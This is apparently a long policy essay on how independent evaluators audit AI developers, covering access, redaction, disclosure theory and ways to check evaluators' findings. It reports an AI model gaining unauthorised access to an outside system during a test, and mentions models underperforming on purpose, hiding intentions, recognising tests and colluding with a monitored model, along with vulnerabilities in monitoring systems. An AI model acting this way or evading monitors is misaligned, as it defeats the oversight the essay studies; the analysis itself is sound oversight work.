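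A usable rule separates what employees can share freely, what they have to ask about first and what they must never share. The last category can be small, as Anthropic's is. Examples also help, because a phrase such as "sensitive information" could cover nearly everything an evaluator wants to know.

Employees also need a named person to ask, with a deputy for absences. That person should answer in writing, ideally within a day, and shouldn't manage the work under evaluation. The company should promise not to discipline anyone for following the answer. An employee who suspects the company of hiding a problem can't be expected to ask its permission to mention it, so employees also need a second route, perhaps through the board committee that receives the evaluator's reports.

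The developer's official contact needs the same protection as everyone else. Korbak held that role and, by his account, lost his job because of how he performed it. A developer should record what the contact may share and appoint at least two people to the role. Having more than one contact also keeps the relationship from depending on a single friendship, and research on companies suggests that trust between organisations improves performance more reliably than trust between individuals.

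### Walls inside the evaluator

Developers worry about the security of the secrets they share with evaluators, and two security incidents at METR show why. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to some publicly available models and used up a lot of METR's credits. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed, but METR (2026) reports that they failed.

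As one precaution, an evaluator can keep information from staff who don't need it. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information restricted to a single project. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, staff call it by an animal codename, and only those working on the evaluation can see the model's outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them against confirming that they don't have access to a model, because a series of such denials could reveal which models they do have.

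Confidentiality is stricter still for the METR team embedded at Anthropic. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, and it may also protect r, because a METR researcher who wants a joint project with Anthropic to go well can't press for a gentler assessment without knowing what is in it.

But information walls also make it harder for colleagues to catch the embedded team's mistakes. If only that team can see the evidence, the people best placed to question its conclusions are the developer's own staff, who will tend to challenge the unfavourable ones. The evaluator should therefore give access to one senior reviewer who does not work at the developer's office. The reviewer would sign the same confidentiality agreement, examine the evidence and record an opinion before the developer sees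 a draft. This would take some of an expert's time and give one more person access to confidential information.

Walls between an evaluator's teams can also confuse readers. On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR published a separate assessment of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. The three reviewers, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had started under older terms and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states this at the top and calls the review "relatively lightweight". Someone who saw only METR's name might assume that six people inside Anthropic had checked the section. An evaluator whose teams have different levels of access should say in every publication which team did the work.

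### Job moves, shares and rotation

Credit rating analysts favoured the particular companies that later hired them, so the most useful rule for an evaluator's employees covers only the developer they are assessing. They should not discuss jobs with the developer during the assessment, and should tell their manager at once if it approaches them. A one-year wait before joining that developer, like the one for senior bank examiners, would make a job offer less tempting without ruling out jobs at other developers.

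Moves from the developer to the evaluator also need a rule. A former employee of the developer knows where to look but shouldn't assess work they helped to do. The usual concern is that they will be too lenient, though someone the developer dismissed could be too harsh. In either case, someone else should write the conclusions.

The ban on owning shares in the developer should also cover the partners of embedded staff, because a household gains from the shares whichever partner owns them. Ties through donors are harder to judge. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile critique, traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that received money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof. Even if the suspicion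 is right, no METR employee gets richer when Anthropic's value rises. Evaluators should still disclose such ties, since they may hesitate to embarrass a company that their donors' money depends on.

The critique is stronger on social ties, because it quotes METR's disclosure that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. That would be a cheap way to reassure readers. Before assigning someone to assess a developer, METR could also ask them to declare any partner, housemate or close friend who works there.

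Rotation limits the ties that form after the work begins. Studies of audit tenure are inconclusive on when to replace an entire organisation, but replacing only individuals preserves more knowledge of the developer's systems. OpenAI chose a similar compromise for its internal Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this balanced continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). No public evidence shows whether it has worked.

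For a team of six, replacing two people every six months would keep each person in post for 18 months and always leave four who know the systems. But it would require four new people a year, more than a tenth of METR's staff if Gyges' figure of about 35 employees is right. Replacing one person every four months would require only three new people a year and let each stay for two years.

Even that may be hard for a small team with too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Rotation would add training to that load, so the evaluator may have to expand the team first. Rotation would make no sense for Apollo's four months at OpenAI, because its staff are more likely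 to leave just as they have learned whom to ask.

### Signs of too much distance and too much closeness

An evaluator is probably too distant if:

- its staff learn about the developer's incidents from the press
- every answer comes in writing from the same contact
- no employee has ever approached it without an invitation
- the developer selects the records, and the evaluator has nothing to check the selection against
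- its staff read mainly AI-written summaries because they have no time for the originals.

Signs that it has become too close are harder to notice from inside:

- Its staff accept explanations over lunch that they would once have checked in the logs.
- Nearly every change to a draft makes the developer look better.
- Someone on the team hopes to work for the developer.
- People discuss how a finding will affect the next invitation before they have agreed on how serious it is.

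Someone at the evaluator who never works on site should go through both lists with the team every month or two, because an evaluator can have both problems at once. The Hugging Face investigators had so little time that they relied on AI summaries, yet they were already worried about future invitations. A longer stay would have eased the time pressure but not the worry. The developer could address the worry by committing to the next investigation before the evaluator starts writing up the current one.

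## Publishing findings and handling redactions

If the contract lets the developer delete passages from a report, an evaluator can find a serious problem and describe it in the draft, and the public may still never learn of it. Publication terms therefore limit r, the reporting probability, before anyone knows what there is to report. They also affect d, because a developer will show less to evaluators who can publish whatever they see.

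### Four kinds of publication terms

Publication terms mostly fall into four kinds, listed here from the weakest to the strongest for the evaluator:

- Approval: the evaluator can publish only what the developer accepts.
- Hidden redaction: the developer can delete passages, and the evaluator can't tell readers that it did.
- Open redaction: the developer can delete some kinds of information, but the evaluator can say so and dispute the decision in public.
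- Free publication: the developer can delete nothing.

| Arrangement | Publication terms |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of unreleased models, 2025 | Approval |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Approval |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Hidden redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Redaction, and no results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Open redaction, with a special rule for what employees say |
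| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Open redaction |
| Anyone testing a public model independently | Free publication |

The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 show how broad approval requirements can be. They classed as confidential both the contract's terms and anything an evaluator discovered by using an unreleased model. An evaluator who signed could not have told readers what it had agreed to withhold. OpenAI said in its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had the final say over what its system cards included from evaluators' reports.

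In practice, approval can be less restrictive than it sounds. METR published a report on GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed it. Lucas Sato of METR later said in an online comment that the deletions were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said they affected neither the conclusions nor the tone. But nothing in the published contract terms guaranteed METR the same freedom with a more damaging report.

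Anthropic requires evaluators to get approval before publishing only in its lowest tier of access. Reuters reports that evaluators in the two higher tiers can publish without approval, and can publicly challenge a redaction as long as they don't reveal what it covers. According to CNA, the material Anthropic can remove from METR's reports includes customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR isn't supposed to see most of this material, so Anthropic should rarely need to redact it, and frequent redactions would be a warning sign.

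The tiers also give reviewers an incentive to soften their findings. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio stronger publication rights after its current review, so SecureBio is reviewing the company that will decide whether it gets those rights. The approval requirement didn't stop SecureBio from publishing a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. Still, Anthropic could remove the incentive by setting the conditions for stronger rights in advance and making them independent of the findings.

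Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI, one about what training rewarded and one about tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. Readers may therefore see a conclusion without its evidence, which is frustrating but much better than seeing neither.

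Transluce has a tighter limit because, thezvi reports, it can't publish results about internal-only models. If OpenAI's alignment tests worked well on released models but failed on a more capable internal one, Transluce could tell OpenAI but not the public. It might never be able to publish that finding, since some models are never released.

No embedded evaluator is known to be able to publish freely, and demanding that freedom would probably be a mistake. In the earlier example, there was a problem in 13% of the cases where the distant evaluator gave a clean report. With an embedded evaluator subject to open redaction, with a d of 0.8 and an r of 0.85, that figure would fall to 7%, so an evaluator might reasonably accept some redaction in return for much better access. Hidden redaction is worse because readers can't tell how far it has lowered r.

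### The July–August 2026 pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI employees accompanied the two researchers on site.

OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information. CNA reports that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two organisations could not independently disclose those redactions. They could tell readers about this rule, but not whether OpenAI had redacted anything.

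The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. By then, OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. This gave readers independent evidence that the monitoring had vulnerabilities, but only OpenAI's word that it had fixed them. Readers also couldn't tell whether the 61 pages contained criticism that the summary left out.

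OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details secret. A full account of how to evade a monitor would help attackers and could end up in the training data of the agents the monitor is meant to watch. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, METR and Redwood said they had not intended the pilot to give the public full transparency about the system. A long private report and a short public one were a defensible compromise for a first attempt at deep access.

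The need to hide an exploit doesn't justify hiding that something was redacted. OpenAI accepted more openness in another project that overlapped with the pilot. The report by Wijk and colleagues on the Hugging Face breach opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. METR and Redwood could have included a similar statement in their October summary without helping an attacker. They expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

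### What the companies first sought

Days after Amodei promised in September to let evaluators publish without editorial control, OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies were also discussing whether to have employees observe embedded teams at work, and whether to bar embedded evaluators from working at another company at the same time.

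Anthropic replied that this did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, which leaves open the possibility that it was accurate for some. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

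The sources were anonymous, and the companies' replies describe their positions when they were asked, so both accounts could be true. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that METR could publish without the company's approval. Reuters doesn't establish what changed Anthropic's mind, but the public promises probably gave evaluators something to hold the company to. More than 200 researchers had also signed the September letter, which asks for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

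Anthropic requires its approval for new evaluators' reports because these evaluators are still learning how its models operate. New evaluators probably do make more factual mistakes, but a developer only needs to see the draft and comment on it to correct them. If the evaluator rejects a correction, the developer can publish its own reply. Requiring approval also lets the developer block an accurate report.

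### Attestation: publishing what employees say

Employees' remarks are hard to publish even under generous publication terms. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor stopped working for a week during training. To publish this, Apollo needs either independent evidence, perhaps from the monitor's logs, or an attestation (a formal statement from OpenAI that the information is true). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

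The rule has advantages. Engineers sometimes misremember, and an attestation makes the company responsible for the claim without naming the engineer. A company will also take more care over a formal statement than an employee does in casual conversation. OpenAI told NPR, in a story republished by Boise State Public Radio, that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally.

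The main drawback is that asking for an attestation reveals to OpenAI what someone has told Apollo. If only three people knew about the broken monitor, their managers could easily guess who talked. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking for attestations in batches, with routine questions mixed in, and by searching the records before asking about anything sensitive.

A refusal is also ambiguous, since OpenAI might decline because the claim is false, because it is true but confidential, or because nobody can confirm it. Readers can make sense of a refusal only if Apollo can describe the question. They learn much more from "OpenAI declined to say whether this monitor ran throughout training" than from "OpenAI declined one request". The agreement should therefore require OpenAI to give its reason for declining, and should let Apollo publish the subject of the request.

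### What readers can infer from silence

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why hiding bad news can fail. Readers treat a company's silence as bad news if they know the company has evidence, if the company can withhold the evidence but can't lie about it, and if publishing costs nothing.

Suppose an evaluator gives each model a safety score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, all equally likely, and the developer decides whether to publish it. If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume the average score, 50, so developers with a 75 or a 100 would publish. Readers would then realise that the remaining developers had scored 50 or less, with an average of 25, so those with a 50 would publish too. That would lower the average among the silent developers to 12.5, and those with a 25 would publish. Only developers with a 0 would still be silent,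 and readers would infer that score from their silence.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, that this reasoning breaks down if readers aren't sure the company has any evidence. Suppose they think there is only a 50% chance that anyone evaluated the model. A silent developer may then have nothing to publish, in which case the best guess about its model is still 50. Developers with a 0 or a 25 can hide among the developers that had no evaluation. The score that readers infer from silence is the average over all of them:

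(0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 25) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 27.5 / 0.7 ≈ 39

A developer with a score of 25 looks better if it doesn't publish, while one with a score of 50 still gains by publishing. The table shows the same calculation for other beliefs about whether an evaluation took place.

| Chance, in readers' eyes, that an evaluation took place | Scores the developer hides | Score readers infer from silence |
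|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 18 |
| 50% | 0 and 25 | 39 |
| 10% | 0 and 25 | 48 |

When hardly anyone knows about an evaluation, a developer with the worst possible model can say nothing and people will assume the model is nearly average. Developers and evaluators should therefore announce an engagement before either of them knows the results. A later announcement is much less useful, because a developer could announce only the evaluations that went well. The announcement needs to include the evaluator's name, the question and the report's due date, because readers can't tell that a report is missing until it is due. If the work ends early, the evaluator should be free to say so.

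OpenAI followed part of this rule in November when, as ITPro recounts, it named its four assessors and described their tasks before they had reported their findings. Apollo has promised two reports, so if only one appears, readers will know to ask about the other.

Other developers have disclosed too little for readers to assess their safety testing. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in late 2025, its documentation mentioned no safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company might have run tests and not published the results, and that outsiders had no way to know. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, told the Future of Life Institute that it intended to share its model with independent evaluators but preferred not to name them. It also said it had committed to reproducing an independent report without redactions. Outsiders can't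 easily check that commitment without knowing whose report to look for.

An evaluator can also agree to terms that prevent readers from knowing why a company is missing from a report. METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore have joined, disliked what METR found and left, and readers would see only the companies that stayed, which is the situation Dye described.

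METR acknowledges that it offered the silent exit because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It says this dependence affected both the design of the exercise and its judgement calls, including how often it contested redactions. The exit may have persuaded more companies to take part. None of the four had the right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. In the next round, METR could still let companies withdraw but publish the list of participants at the start.

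The same theory explains why open redaction is much better than hidden redaction. Readers who can see a redaction know that evidence exists, so they will suspect a developer that deletes too much. If the evaluator can't mention the redaction, readers may not know that anything was removed. Real readers are probably less sceptical than those in the theory, though, and a developer may have an innocent reason for a redaction. The evaluator therefore has to describe the redaction and say whether the reason for it is good.

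### How much secrecy is justified?

Besides their reputations, developers have model weights to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives their owners a strong incentive to prevent leaks and theft of the weights. Stolen weights could also threaten national security or help people misuse the model. Evaluators rarely need to publish anything close to the weights, so these risks justify strict security but few redactions.

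A report that explains how to bypass a safeguard against biological misuse could help someone bypass it. This danger often shrinks once the developer has fixed the flaw, so delaying publication may be enough. Evaluators could disclose immediately that a flaw exists and how serious it is, then publish the method after an agreed period. If the developer hasn't fixed the flaw by then, the evaluator could keep withholding the method but report that the flaw is still unfixed.

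Trade secrets are harder to handle because they may stay valuable for years. Under one of the contract excerpts OpenAI released, most confidentiality obligations ended after two years, but trade secrets stayed protected for as long as they remained secret. That distinction is reasonable, but a developer could call almost any detail of training a trade secret, so someone other than the developer has to check such claims.

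When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it could see the passages redacted from the public version. It assessed what kind of information was missing, whether the stated reason was right, whether the redaction fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found all five redactions broadly justified, because publishing the passages would have somewhat harmed Anthropic's interests without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, METR thought that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm, and that the label on another was incomplete.

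This suggests that a developer can redact honestly, at least when it knows an evaluator will comment on its choices. But five passages from one company can't show how developers behave when the missing text is damaging. The method takes little effort, and any evaluator with open redaction could apply it to its own reports. For each deletion, the report would state the approximate length, the developer's reason, and whether the evaluator agrees. A general statement that no "important" information is missing is less informative, because it depends on the evaluator's idea of importance. In its study of the four companies, METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

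Rules about redaction also don't cover rewriting. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their findings. Such changes often improve a report, but if a finding moves from the summary to page 40, most readers will miss it, and no redaction statement will mention the move. An evaluator can guard against this by settling its main conclusions, and their order, before the developer sees a draft. If a conclusion changes after that, the evaluator should explain why in the published report.

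### A full report for a regulator or the board

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, but someone other than the developer's managers can still read it. Under the White House accord, evaluators report to a committee of the developer's board. The committee can see trade secrets without risk to the company, and it has the authority to make managers fix a problem. But directors have a duty to the company and may be reluctant to act on a finding that would delay a profitable release. Unless the evaluator can also publish, the people at risk have to rely on the directors' judgement.

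A government body has no stake in the release, and it may already have staff who can handle classified information. If the US centre had the 61 pages from the summer pilot, for example, it could check whether the public summary was fair and test the fixes that METR and Redwood had not verified. Bank examiners already report in much this way, but AI regulators mostly lack similar powers. The New York Fed's deference to banks before 2008 also suggests that powers alone are not enough. Developers may also fear that a government will leak their secrets or use a report for political ends.

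A confidential report is a useful addition to a public one but a poor substitute for it. The evaluator could send the same full text to the developer, the board committee and a government institute on the same day, so that managers could not soften it before it reached the board. The public version would state who had received the full text and whether the two versions reached the same conclusions. If they differed, at least one reader outside the company would know and could ask why.

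## Checking whether the evaluation worked

A clean report can read the same whether the model is safe, the tests were weak or the evaluator was reluctant to report a problem. To tell these apart, readers have to check whether the evaluator has ever publicly disagreed with the developer, whether anyone verified the fixes, whether a second evaluator found the same things, and whether later incidents revealed problems that the first one had missed. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a good case for applying these checks, because METR has published several and describes in detail how it produced them.

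### What METR took on trust in 2025

METR spent about two months reviewing Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the non-public evidence METR saw included the full report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the company's reasons for deciding that Opus 4 had not passed one of the company's thresholds for dangerous autonomy.

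METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently weaken a relevant ability. Another was that nobody had observed the model deliberately underperforming on tests during training. METR could not publish the answers.

To test those answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them privately, but METR completed only one interview before publication. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though this is reassuring only about what that employee knew.

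METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had increased between models. It also had only the company's word that no employee had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage. METR acknowledged at the time that it had taken many claims on good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

METR's questions exposed one mistake. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. The mistake apparently came from miscommunication inside the company. Asking for details can keep an evaluator from repeating a developer's honest mistake.

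### A conclusion the evidence didn't support

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

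The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR objected to the miscount and warned that questioning only the people with worrying answers could bias the result. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

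METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers completely. For example, AI systems might run and analyse all the experiments while people still chose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Someone who read only METR's verdict would not know how little of the support for it came from Anthropic's report.

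METR published two versions of this review in May. The updated version dropped two objections because METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing survey answer and to add to the report the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the tool improvements. METR kept its other objections and still judged the evidence inadequate. METR (2026) recommends reading the original version, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

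Publishing both versions shows readers what the developer's revisions achieved. In 2025, METR counted 23 issues in an earlier draft and 12 in the final review, some of which were new. METR says Anthropic addressed many of the original issues, but readers can't see what happened to each one.

### What disagreement proves about independence

When METR wrote its May review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR criticised the evidence anyway, and Anthropic redacted nothing and kept working with METR afterwards. This is good reason to think that METR will publish some unwelcome findings and that Anthropic will tolerate them.

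METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in each of its reviews from October 2025 and March, May and November 2026. An honest evaluator would do this if the risk was low. An evaluator reluctant to challenge the developer might also accept the conclusion while criticising the reasoning, because that looks independent but does the developer little harm.

Suppose a reader thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be frank or reluctant to criticise. A frank evaluator would criticise weak evidence 90% of the time, and a reluctant one 60% of the time, so such criticism raises the chance that the evaluator is frank only from 50% to 60%. When a model is too dangerous to release, a frank evaluator would say so publicly 90% of the time, and a reluctant one 10% of the time, so a public warning would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why disagreements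 that are risky for the evaluator are much better evidence of frankness than safe ones.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a separate investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, mainly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. METR had objected in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked this possibility.

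It is unclear how unwelcome this finding was. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, from ETV Bharat (2026), quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's chief executive had already called for a slowdown, and faster progress might even appeal to investors as the company prepared to go public. A finding that delayed a profitable release would test the relationship more.

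The November finding is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can see that METR disagreed with Anthropic but can't judge who was right. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report.

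### Did anyone verify the fixes?

By the time the public hears about a problem, developers often say they have fixed it. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes to its monitoring when they published their summary. After a similar exercise at Anthropic, METR (2026) reported in March that the company had patched some of the vulnerabilities a METR staff member had found, which implies that others were still open.

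To verify a fix, an evaluator should repeat the original attack and then try variations on it, because a patch can block the reported attack without fixing the underlying weakness. The evaluator also needs to test the system in use, since the developer may have fixed a prototype but not yet installed the change everywhere.

By comparing reviews, readers can sometimes see a lack of progress that one review alone wouldn't show. In October 2025, METR objected that Anthropic's alignment tests might be misleading because Opus 4 could recognise them. Five months later, METR's main disagreement about Opus 4.6 was the same. Anthropic may still have worked hard on the problem, since no developer has solved it.

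Fixes are easier to check when the recommendation includes a number. In its March review, METR advised Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of activity to nearly 100%. A later evaluator can check whether monitoring reached that level, whereas almost any change would satisfy a recommendation to "strengthen monitoring".

### Estimating what two evaluators missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. The same method gives a rough estimate of how many problems two evaluators have both missed.

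Suppose one evaluator finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second evaluator found 4 of the first one's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the problems that exist, its 10 are a third of the total:

12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together the evaluators found 18 different problems (12 + 10 − 4), which leaves about 12 of the estimated 30 unseen. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the number of problems both evaluators found.

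| Problems on both lists | Estimated total | Found by at least one evaluator | Apparently unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 8 | 15 | 14 | 1 |

With numbers this small, one more or one fewer shared problem changes the estimate a lot, so the result is only a rough guide. The method also assumes that both evaluators examined the same things, that all problems are about equally easy to find, and that one evaluator finding a problem doesn't make the other more likely to find it. If the evaluators divide the work, the overlap will be small and the estimate far too high.

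### Why similar evaluators give false comfort

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose there are 30 problems, but both evaluators learned their methods from the same people and use similar tests, which can reveal only 15 of them. If one evaluator finds 12 and the other finds 10, about 8 will be the same. The formula then gives a total of 15, and since the evaluators have found 14 between them, only one problem seems to remain undiscovered. In fact 16 do, including the 15 that their methods can't detect.

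A third evaluator with different methods could expose the error. Suppose a team from an ordinary security firm finds 9 problems, and only 4 of them are among the 14 already known. The estimated total rises to 14 × 9 / 4, or about 32. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that when evaluating AI agents, agreement between evaluators with different approaches can increase confidence in a result, while disagreement can reveal vague definitions and other limits.

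The formula also can't count a finding that both evaluators decide is too damaging to publish, because it will appear on neither list.

METR and Apollo Research seem to be examining the same OpenAI training run, so readers may be able to compare their findings. But the two organisations belong to the same small community, and evaluators sometimes talk to each other. During the 2025 review, Anthropic let METR discuss an early version of Opus 4 with Apollo, which had tested it. Such conversations probably improve each evaluator's work, but they make agreement between evaluators less informative. Each evaluator could send its written findings to a third party before comparing notes with the other.

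Agreement between an internal and an external review should be interpreted with similar care. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came with an internal review and an external one from METR. METR had seen a draft of the internal review early in its own work, so the two reviews don't count as independent confirmations of the report's conclusions.

Two evaluation teams that rely on the same language model to read transcripts can miss the same problems. METR advised Anthropic to use several language models for important checks, and to have people verify the results, because a single model might miss something or even collude with the model it was checking.

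Someone other than the developer's managers could also choose the second evaluator. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps select the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not.

### Planted problems

A more direct way to estimate an evaluator's d is to plant problems and count how many it finds. If it finds 5 of 10 planted problems and also reports 12 real ones, it has probably found about half of the real ones, which suggests a total of 24. This is the two-evaluator method with the planted problems as one of the lists. The engineers' back-checks in Gujarat tested auditors in a similar way, but with real pollution instead of planted problems.

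AI researchers already train "model organisms", models with a fault hidden in them on purpose, to see whether auditors can find it. Anthropic cited such trials in its 2025 report, but METR thought it might have overstated their significance. The planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so METR was not surprised that auditors caught them, especially auditors who could see the training data. It worried about rarer or more sophisticated misbehaviour, which the trials hardly tested.

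Planted problems therefore need to resemble the ones people worry about. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of examples of agent misbehaviour. It dropped the idea after consulting the company's researchers, because the behaviours in the collection didn't match those the monitors were meant to detect. METR's later attack on Anthropic's monitoring produced transcripts of agents making covert attacks, which would probably be more realistic test material.

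Even a perfect score leaves doubt, because an evaluator that finds 74% of problems on average would still find all 10 planted ones about one time in 20. The developer could also plant easy problems, so a third party should choose the problems and reveal the answers only after the evaluator has submitted its list.

Planted problems are also a poor test of whether an evaluator will report the real problems it finds. Reporting a planted fault embarrasses no one, so the evaluator has little reason to hold back. It could report every planted problem and still play down a real one a week before a launch.

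### What later incidents revealed

METR (2026) wrote in March that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. But in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Nobody had noticed this when METR wrote, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed it in September. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet.

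The incident shows that "no known incidents" is reassuring only to the extent that the search for them was thorough. It doesn't show that METR's conclusion was wrong. The incident was not a catastrophe, it happened outside public use, and METR's list of evidence includes no transcripts from those tests. METR had also warned that Opus 4.6 might be misbehaving in undetected ways, partly because METR knew of lapses that Anthropic's assessment had not caught.

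Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. An evaluator's request can therefore help a developer find gaps in its own search, even before the evaluator reads the material.

Anthropic then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that catches only 60% of incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

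When an incident comes to light, readers can check whether earlier evaluators should have caught the problem. For example, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers (automated filters) that the company had not noticed. If an outside evaluator tested those classifiers during the gap and approved them, its d was too low, but if nobody asked it to look at them, the evaluation's scope was too narrow.

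### Can six people cover a large developer?

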